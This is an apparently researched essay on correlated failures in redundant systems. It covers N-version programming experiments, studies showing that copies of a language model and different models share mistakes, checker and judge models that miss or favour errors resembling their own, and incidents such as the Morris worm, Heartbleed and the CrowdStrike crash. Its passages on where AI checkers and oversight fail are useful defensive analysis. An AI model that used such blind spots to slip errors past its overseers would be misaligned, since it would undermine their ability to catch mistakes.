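Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when a manager makes them use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that a program from each fails on the same input is

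E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose each method fails half the time on 1 percent of inputs and never on the rest. The two programs then fail together on 0.25 percent of all inputs if both methods have the same hard inputs, and never if they have none in common.

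Littlewood and colleagues found little evidence that engineers can count on a negative covariance. Miller and Littlewood calculated a negative covariance from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but data from programs with natural errors gave a positive one. Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive, as long as their hard inputs don't coincide completely. However, a pair that includes a much weaker method can do worse than two programs written with the better method.

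The benefits of variety are clearest when one correct program is enough, for example when either of two programs can shut down a reactor. With a majority vote, more variety can increase failures. Suppose three unusual inputs each make up 1 percent of all inputs. Program A fails on inputs 1 and 2, program B on 2 and 3, and program C on 1 and 3. Each program fails on 2 percent of inputs, but a vote among them fails on 3 percent, because two of the three are wrong on every unusual input. A vote among three copies of A would fail on only 2 percent.

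Checking another worker's output is closer to the reactor case, because a bad result gets through only if one worker makes an error and the checker misses it. A copy that checks by solving the problem again will find the same tasks hard. If it instead runs the program against tests, as Carlini's workers did on the compiler, its blind spots will probably differ, even though its weights are the same. So assigning copies different ways of working may be more useful than asking several for an opinion.

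Changing the input can also keep identical copies from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair survived 82 percent of software failures, because many faults appeared only in particular internal states and the two machines were rarely in the same one. In an experiment they also cite, researchers slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail. The program failed again between 0 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the fault. Workers with different contexts may get some of this protection automatically, and rewording the task for each one could add more. Neither would help with a misconception that appears however the task is worded.

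### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the best-known test of N-version programming in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for the same specification. Each program had to read radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. One condition was whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

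The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million more tests and compared its 241 outputs with those of a reference program. They estimated that this was equivalent to about twenty years of use.

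The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, about 127 such tests would have been expected, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99 percent confidence. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

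The shared faults were more than simple slips. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. Comparing cosines is correct in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so attending the same classes could not explain them.

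About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, testing makes workers more reliable, but they share more of the errors that remain. The worker in the earlier example had 4 percent separate errors and 1 percent common ones. If testing removes three quarters of the separate errors and none of the common ones, the error rate falls from 5 to 2 percent while β rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A vote can then remove at most half of the remaining errors.

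Littlewood and colleagues report that in Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. Some groups of three, however, were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group. The experiment also covered only one small problem and used student programmers.

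An operator who can't assume independence has to measure the failure rate of the whole team, which is feasible if the required rate isn't too low. According to Littlewood and colleagues, about 4,600 tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for the most demanding systems. Language-model workers make large tests cheaper, but the tests measure the real failure rate only if they resemble the tasks the workers will meet in use.

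### The same problem, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million tests.

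More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 predicted if they failed independently. This comparison understates how alike the programs were, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for roughly 85 of the predicted 115.

Each of the three programming languages had 419 tests on which at least two programs failed. The total for all three together was only 429, so the tests must have been nearly the same in each language. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

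Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

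Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity explains some smaller groups of failures, which depended on how programs compared angles very close to a limit. It explains the circle mistake less convincingly, because a program that gets the geometry wrong does not do what the specification asks. A warning in the specification might still have prevented the mistake.

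Voting helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

But most of the improvement came from outvoting the one very poor program, which by itself added 218 to the single-program mean. Voting helped much less with the circle mistake. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 tests. A group of three then fails on those tests if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 groups, or 31 percent. Those failures alone give groups of three a mean of 131. So on these tests, voting reduced the failure rate only from 37.5 to 31 percent, about what Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. A vote among all 48 programs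 would have given the right answer, because the mistaken ones were in the minority.

Variety also improved reliability less than choosing the right model would have. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed in the million. An operator who had used only Codex would have done better than the average mixed group. This bears on the software engineer Les Hatton's old question of whether several versions are worth more than one good one. But it is easy to see in hindsight that Codex was the better choice, and a different problem might have exposed a weakness that all the Codex programs shared.

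Ron and colleagues did not measure how often repeated runs of one combination of harness, model and language fail together, because each combination produced only one program. That is the most important comparison for copies of one model. Their data do offer a hint, because 65 percent of pairs of failing programs from the same harness failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different harnesses. But programs from the same harness usually came from different models or were in different languages, so they were not true copies.

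Littlewood and Miller's formula implies that, on average across the combinations, two runs of the same combination will fail together at least as often as two runs of different combinations. The formula doesn't give the size of the difference, and benchmark measurements of shared errors cover only other kinds of task. A direct test would have one model write the program 48 times and count how many versions contain the circle mistake. If nearly all did, voting among copies would make the error almost certain. If 37.5 percent did, as in the mixed group, a vote among nine copies would still fail on those tests 22 percent of the time.

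## How often language models make the same mistakes

Benchmark questions take little work to answer, so researchers can run one model hundreds of times on the same question and count how often it makes the same mistake. These repeated runs are the closest match to a team of copies, though studies that compare different models are better known.

### Repeated runs of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Fortuna and Bertalanič counted errors in powers of ten, so an estimate a hundred times too high has an error of 2, and split each error into three parts:

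error = the model's average error over all questions + its extra error on this question + the chance error of this run

All copies share the first two parts, so averaging their answers can shrink only the third. For the typical model, the second part accounted for 91 percent of the variation in errors, and the errors of two runs had a correlation of 0.91. Thirty copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of workers. The average error of a team of thirty was only 1.7 percent smaller than a single copy's. It would have been 74 to 79 percent smaller if the runs had erred independently around the right answer.

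On any one question, the random errors of separate runs were uncorrelated, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies for copies that don't communicate. The copies erred in the same direction because they all drew from the same distribution of answers, which was centred away from the correct one.

Most remedies had little effect. Raising the temperature changed a team's error by at most about 1 percent. Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within a team by 93 percent but left the shared error almost unchanged, so the teams appeared much more certain than their accuracy justified. Giving each copy a different prompt seemed to help, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

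These were fairly small models, and a single run came within the right order of magnitude on only 12 to 34 percent of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used stronger models and found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated runs of one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If every worker errs on a share p of questions and the correlation is r, the chance that a second worker errs when the first has erred is

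r + (1 − r)p

With an error rate p of 15 percent, a second copy of the same model also errs on 83 percent of the questions that the first gets wrong. A different model errs on 51 percent of them, and a model whose errors were independent of the first's would err on 15 percent.

Two wrong answers do less harm if they differ, because the disagreement alerts the operator. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often they match. Althoubi used Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or write out a chain of reasoning first, with the same weights in both modes. The table gives the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical, for the larger of two models:

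| Problems | Direct answers | With reasoning | If wrong options were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics, open answers) | 30% | 49% | – |
| AIME (harder mathematics, open answers) | 10% | 19% | – |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, four options) | 61% | 74% | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 59% | 77% | 11% |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, but it also made them rarer. The share of problems that fewer than half the runs got right fell from 37 to 14 percent. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much as it did without reasoning. An operator who switches to the reasoning mode can therefore expect fewer failures, but agreement between copies will be a weaker sign that an answer is right.

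Althoubi cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time on GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80 percent of its runs agreed. The figure is rough because students on a course collected the runs without recording the exact version of the model. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the model favoring certain positions in the list of answers. Shuffling the answers separately for each copy could remove this source of agreement.

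Voting among more runs can even make a right answer less likely when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a single run with a vote among 64. For two small models, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on more than half of the GPQA-Diamond problems.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a fixed preference for certain wrong answers is enough to explain why runs of the same model agree on them. They estimated each model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, simulated independent answers based on those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with that in the model's other runs. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement in five models with public weights. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent on GPQA-Diamond and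 59 to 78 percent on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from a separate collection, so the remainder may reflect changes in settings between runs.

### New prompts and new contexts

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried to make copies reason differently. Eight runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, voted on the answer to each of 50 olympiad-level problems. When all eight had the same prompt, the vote was right on an average of 39.3 problems over 21 attempts. With three different mixtures of prompts, which told some copies to begin with small cases or to work backwards, it was right on 40, 40 and 38. These differences could easily be chance, since scores with a single prompt typically varied by 1.7 from one attempt to the next.

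Nitarach concludes that random sampling had already removed the correlation between runs, because all 19 estimates of it were negative, but the formula used can only give negative values. For a problem that v of N runs got right, it compares the share of pairs in which both runs were right with the square of v/N. This simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every model and problem, which gives the values Nitarach reports, −0.14 for eight runs and −0.5 for three. The formula also leaves out problems that every run got right or every run got wrong, where the shared errors would be. A simpler explanation for Nitarach's result is that the alternative prompts were no better than the original. Teams that used only one of them solved 36 to 39 problems.

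Having a model write in two different formal languages has modestly reduced shared mistakes. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. Pairs of specifications in the same language had the same wrong meaning at a rate of 25.2 percent on one set of tasks and 10.1 percent on another. When one model wrote the pair in two languages, the rates were 21.9 and 5.7 percent.

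All these experiments gave the copies short, self-contained problems, so they provide little evidence about the effect of different contexts. Copies working on a long project read different files and accumulate different histories. This might make their errors less alike than rewording a prompt does, but none of these studies measured it.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

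Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Models sold under different names may therefore be nearly copies of each other.

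They also simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a language model ranks highest. With twenty employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the employers had instead chosen applicants independently at random, fewer than 1 percent would have got none. If all twenty had used one model and got the same ranking, 75 percent would have got none.

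Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are just as accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

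Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA.

### When the checker resembles the builder

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since the similar models were often more accurate. After an adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version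 of the test.

Kim, Garg and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key. The judge therefore marked a wrong answer correct if it had given the same one, and marked a right answer incorrect if it had got that question wrong. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

The measurements above can be used to estimate roughly how many errors a checker would miss if it solved the problem again and compared answers. A second copy of the same model fails on about 83 percent of the problems the first copy gets wrong, and two wrong answers from a reasoning model match about three quarters of the time on multiple-choice questions, so the checker would pass about 62 percent of the builder's errors. If the checker were a different model, the figures would be 51 and 60 percent, and it would pass about 31 percent.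 These numbers come from different tests, so only the size of the gap between the two estimates is informative. The estimates also don't apply to a checker that runs the program.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula that Littlewood and Miller used for pairs of programs to a pair of workers, one that builds and one that checks. If the builder tends to err on tasks that are hard for the checker to judge, more errors get through than if the two failed independently. Ghanem proposes that operators measure this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. Suppose a builder errs on 10 percent of tasks and the checker misses 20 percent of errors that people have planted. If the checker missed the builder's errors at the same rate, errors would get through on 2 percent of tasks. If it misses 60 percent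 of the builder's errors instead, errors get through on 6 percent of tasks and the ratio is 3.

A high ratio could also mean that the planted errors were easier to spot, so they need to be about as subtle as the builder's own errors. Ghanem expects models that write, defend and attack software to share blind spots, but says nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

### The questions that everyone gets wrong

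Even a perfect way of choosing among workers' answers has a limit. Chen calls any method that outputs one of the members' answers a selection policy. This includes a vote, or a router that sends each question to one model. If all members are wrong on a share w of the questions, no selection policy can be right on more than

1 − w

of them, because on the rest there is no right answer to select. If the best single member has accuracy a, the most that a selection policy can add is (1 − w) − a.

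Chen measured w with up to 67 models from 21 providers:

| Test | Questions | Missed by every model | Ceiling | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| Programming contests | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 100% | 84.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, open answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 87.3% | 77% |

Removing the answer options from GPQA-Diamond made joint failures appear. When 52 models each choose among four options, at least one is likely to pick the right one, even if only by luck. Most real work has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate w. But the counts are small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for MATH-500 is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. An error in an answer key would also look like a joint failure.

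The correlations between pairs of models do not determine w, the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. If all three fail on the same quarter of the questions, and each fails alone on one of the other three quarters, w is 25 percent. If instead each pair fails together on a different quarter, and all three models are right on the last, w is zero. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

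In Chen's MATH-500 data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the language models would get 2.1 percent of questions wrong, less than half the real figure. The prediction was accurate for two language models and grew worse as Chen added more. Chen attributes this to a small set of questions that all the language models get wrong, which act much like the common causes in the beta-factor model.

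For copies of one model, w is the share of tasks on which every run fails, and it may be quite low. According to an analysis that Nitarach cites, at least one of 20 runs of gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 olympiad problems, and at least one of 100 runs solved about 49. A vote among eight runs solved 39.3. On many of the problems the vote missed, the model could produce the right answer, but a wrong answer was more common. Reliably checking each answer would recover some of these problems, but adding more votes would not.

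Votes among different models also miss many questions that at least one of the models gets right. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible group of three from 20 to 30 models on three benchmarks. In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed, but the vote beat the best member in only 10, 5 and 0.6 percent of groups on the three benchmarks, respectively. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The best model scored 90.5 percent, and a vote among all 15 scored only 84.3 percent because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

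The ceiling does not limit a team that can produce a new answer. For example, a worker can run a faulty program, read the error message and repair the code, creating an answer that was not among the existing attempts.

### Traders that lean the same way

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity between agents matters when they act on a shared system. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and split each trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The non-corrective part is everything else, including reactions to recent trends or analysts' opinions.

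As more agents trade, the independent non-corrective parts of their trades cancel out, but the correlated parts leave some variance that adding agents cannot remove. In these tests, the remaining variance was about half that of a single model.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence because seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs. Kim, Garg and colleagues did find that the company mattered in their much larger samples. Also, non-corrective trades are not necessarily mistakes.

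Ross and colleagues then ran simulated markets in which copies of one model gradually replaced random traders. With sound information, the price followed the true value more closely as the copies' share grew. In another condition, every copy read eight comments per round claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only copies trading, the price was then five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders. Of the three models in this test, the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction least often, 42 percent of the time.

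This is a clear example of a common shock, since the copies received the same false information and acted on it together. But Ross and colleagues did not run a market in which each copy received a different false story, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the copies being misled in the same direction, rather than from their being misled at all.

### Hard questions or a shared weakness

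Some of the measured overlap between models may arise only because some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written programs fail together. CAPA's estimate of chance agreement depends on overall accuracy and does not adjust for these differences.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed the same two leaderboards as Kim, Garg and colleagues with a method that psychologists use for exams. It assumes that the probability of a right answer is

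Φ(a × θ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Jo and colleagues then looked for correlation that these terms left unexplained. Most of the apparent excess disappeared on HELM, and some correlations became slightly negative. More remained on Hugging Face, where models with a common developer or a common ancestor tended to cluster.

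The adjustment can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates which questions are hard from the models' own failures. If all the models share a weakness, it classifies the affected questions as hard. In a second test by Jo and colleagues, OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, but turned out to be alike when models from other companies were added.

In the extreme case, where thirty copies always give the same answers, each question would look either very easy or very hard, and no correlation would be left after accounting for difficulty. Jo and colleagues also treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that every model tends to choose counts as difficulty, and a common misconception would not show up in the results. They prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

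Goel and colleagues considered whether question difficulty could explain why overlap grows with capability. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the explanation. This finding doesn't show how much overlap would remain after fully adjusting for difficulty.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a briefing from the small research site Future Shock, reports a similar adjustment for question difficulty across 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, and the median correlation after the adjustment was −0.018. Because these are different measures, difficulty does not account for the whole gap between them. In a new test with ten models and 1,500 questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 between model families remained after the adjustment.

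Zinner also gave models instructions that seriously conflicted in meaning, and joint failures became 4.3 times as common. A milder disruption, giving the models the same wrong evidence, had no clear effect on the newer models. So a low correlation on ordinary questions does not guarantee that models will fail independently when they all receive the same bad instructions.

The dispute does not change how often copies of one model fail together. If thirty copies all miss a question, their majority vote will be wrong whether the question is hard for every model or only for this one. But the cause affects which remedy will work. If every available model fails at a task, a checking model from another company will probably miss the error too, so the operator needs a clearer specification, a test that does not rely on a model's judgment, or a better model. If only this model fails, another model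 could catch the error.

The operator cannot tell these cases apart from the copies' own records alone, as the OpenAI example shows. The operator would have to give some of the same tasks to other models or to people and see which of the copies' mistakes they also make. Some of these tasks should contain faulty inputs, such as a project file with contradictory instructions, because tests on ordinary tasks reveal little about how many copies one bad file would mislead.

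## What software monocultures show about shared components

Engineers have run identical software on thousands of machines since the 1980s, so they have many more years of evidence than language model operators about the failures one hidden flaw or bad file can cause.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a self-copying program began to spread across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It became known as the Morris worm, after the student who wrote it. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, traces its success partly to flaws in standard programs that came with many versions of the Unix operating system. One of these, the finger daemon, answered requests for information about a computer's users. It read each request with a library function that didn't check whether the text fitted into the space available. The worm sent too much text, and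 the excess overwrote part of the daemon's memory in a way that let the worm run its own instructions.

The Morris worm of 1988 could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers that ran versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that the worm carried a version of itself for each type and tried both. The attacker therefore needed only one more file to infect two types of computer instead of one. MIT's routers, which ran the university's own code instead of Unix, apparently escaped infection.

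Programmers at MIT had written much of another background program by copying code from the finger daemon, including the flaw. The new program was safe only because it ended in a slightly different way and never used the damaged part of its memory.

Many accounts repeat a guess that the worm infected 6,000 machines. People at MIT told a television crew that it had infected perhaps 10 percent of the university's 2,000 machines, and reporters applied that share to all 60,000 machines on the Internet. Spafford says only that the worm reached thousands.

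Programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures in less than 12 hours, and patches for all the flaws by about 9 p.m. the next day. Every affected site could use the same patches, which is an advantage of sharing software. But many sites had cut off their mail to keep the worm out, and this delayed some critical messages by up to twenty hours.

### A library inside other programs

A shared component is harder to notice when it is part of other products. OpenSSL is a free library that programmers build into web servers and network equipment to encrypt connections. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. An attacker could send OpenSSL a short message, greatly overstate its length, and request it back. OpenSSL did not check the length, so it returned the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and private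 encryption keys.

The flaw had been in released versions for two years. Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers, estimated that it affected 17.5 percent of encrypted websites, which held about half a million certificates from recognised authorities. Many of these sites ran Apache and others ran its competitor nginx, but both web servers used OpenSSL. An operator who had installed both for safety would have had the same flaw in each.

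Heartbleed also shows that the users of a shared component may not fund its testing. Half a million sites could have split the cost of thorough testing and paid almost nothing each, but OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, because every site could use the library whether or not it paid. A company that runs 100,000 copies of a model has a strong reason to test its own protocol, but less reason to test the free libraries in its harness, since competitors would benefit equally.

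### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Falcon receives frequent small files that describe new kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed its customers' Windows computers:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels between Windows programs. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
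2. The test files had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st position. Falcon therefore never tried to read the missing input, either in the 12 automated test cases or in the stress test. The first few files that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific value for the 21st input. An automatic checker approved the file because it relied on the template's definition, which listed 21 inputs.
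4. The next time Windows reported activity on one of these channels, Falcon tried to read a 21st value and went past the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong* reports that it affected 8.5 million machines that were online between then and 05:27, an average of about 109,000 per minute. The Morris worm had to break into each new machine, but CrowdStrike's own delivery system sent the faulty file to all of these machines. The company did not test such files on a small group of machines before releasing them to the rest.

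Microsoft estimated that the 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The rest kept working because they did not run Falcon, had a version older than the February release, or were offline during those 78 minutes.

Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of Falcon, but only with the files that exist at the time. CrowdStrike treats later files as configuration data, so it can send them out without a new certification. If every file needed weeks of testing, customers would be exposed to new attacks for longer. Operators of language-model workers face the same choice between testing and speed. They may test a model and its harness for weeks and then change the system prompt in a minute, and the new prompt may be the first to trigger an old fault.

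Repair was slow because a crashed machine could not download the corrected file. Falcon loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. Many machines therefore crashed again at every restart, and technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. A company whose technicians can repair 50 computers a day would fix a single broken computer within hours but need 40 days to fix 2,000. About 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again after ten days.

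Several simple checks could have prevented the accident. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike wrote one that compares the two input counts when engineers build the program.

### The argument against monoculture

The best-known warning about such failures came two decades earlier. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) pointed out that nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so the same viruses and worms could attack most of the world's computers at once. They concluded that the only way to prevent this was to avoid an operating-system monoculture.

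The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, a co-author, later found three flaws in this reasoning. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) begins with the comparison to the Irish potato famine, in which one disease destroyed a crop of genetically identical plants. Computers with the same operating system are less alike than those potatoes, because they have different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent.

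The second flaw is that the argument understates the drawbacks of diversity. A company that runs two operating systems needs experts in both, and one system secured by experts is safer than two set up by less skilled people. The third is that two systems provide little of the protection that hundreds of potato varieties do. The Morris worm, for example, had versions for two types of machine.

Local differences help less when a failure requires fewer conditions, so Schneier's first point does not apply to every shared component. Differences between computers protected many from the Storm worm but did little against CrowdStrike's file, which needed only an affected version of Falcon and ordinary Windows activity to crash a computer. A project file that every worker reads at the start of a session is closer to the CrowdStrike case.

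### The reply from Birman and Schneider

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers, and the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider gathered experts to assess the danger. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported the findings and advised the Air Force to go ahead. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) then argued more generally that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

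Their argument depends on what an attacker will do next. They distinguish three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine, technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and trust attacks exploit one machine's access to others. The Morris worm used all three. It entered some machines through a debugging option that administrators had left on in the mail program, some through the error in the finger daemon, and some through lists of trusted computers that could log in without a password.

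| Kind of attack | Effect of using one system everywhere | Effect of using several systems |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Experts can set up one system carefully and copy it | Each system is another chance to make a mistake |
| Technology | One error exposes every machine | One error exposes only some machines |
| Trust | The attacker has one set of errors to search | The attacker can enter through the weakest system |

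Birman and Schneider expected attackers to use the easiest method. A uniform, well-configured system removes configuration mistakes, so attackers turn to software errors, and defenders then need artificial diversity to protect against those errors. This argument is weakest at its first step, because the experts believed that configuration mistakes were the main source of vulnerability but, according to Schneider's workshop report, had no data to confirm it.

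The third row of the table depends on how much the machines trust each other. Suppose an operator can run one system on every machine or divide the machines evenly among five, and each system has a 10 percent chance of containing an exploitable error. With one system, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of taking over everything. With five, the chance that at least one has an error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If the machines do not trust each other, each faulty system exposes only the fifth of the machines that run it, and the expected loss is still 10 percent of the machines. If they all trust each other, the attacker can move from one faulty system to the rest, so using five systems raises the risk of losing every machine from 10 percent to 41 percent. An operator who mixes several models in one team but lets every worker edit every file is in the same position as one whose machines all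 trust each other.

### Different underneath, the same on top

Artificial diversity changes details of a program that its users never see. For example, the computer can place the program's code and data at random positions in memory when the program starts. The program works as before, but an attack like the one on the finger daemon usually depends on knowing where they are. An attacker who guesses wrong normally crashes the program without getting control of it.

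If there were 256 equally likely arrangements and an attacker tried one on 100,000 machines, the attack would take over about 390 and might crash most of the others. This is a great improvement if the danger is theft, but not if the machines have to keep running. Schneider's workshop report acknowledges this limitation, and adds that random changes can make debugging harder and that nobody had a good way to measure diversity.

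Random arrangements also leave the program's intended behaviour unchanged, so they would not have stopped the Morris worm from using the mail program's debugging option, which worked as designed. For the same reason, the report calls any successful standard a form of monoculture. Two companies can write entirely different programs for one standard, but if the standard permits something dangerous, both programs will too.

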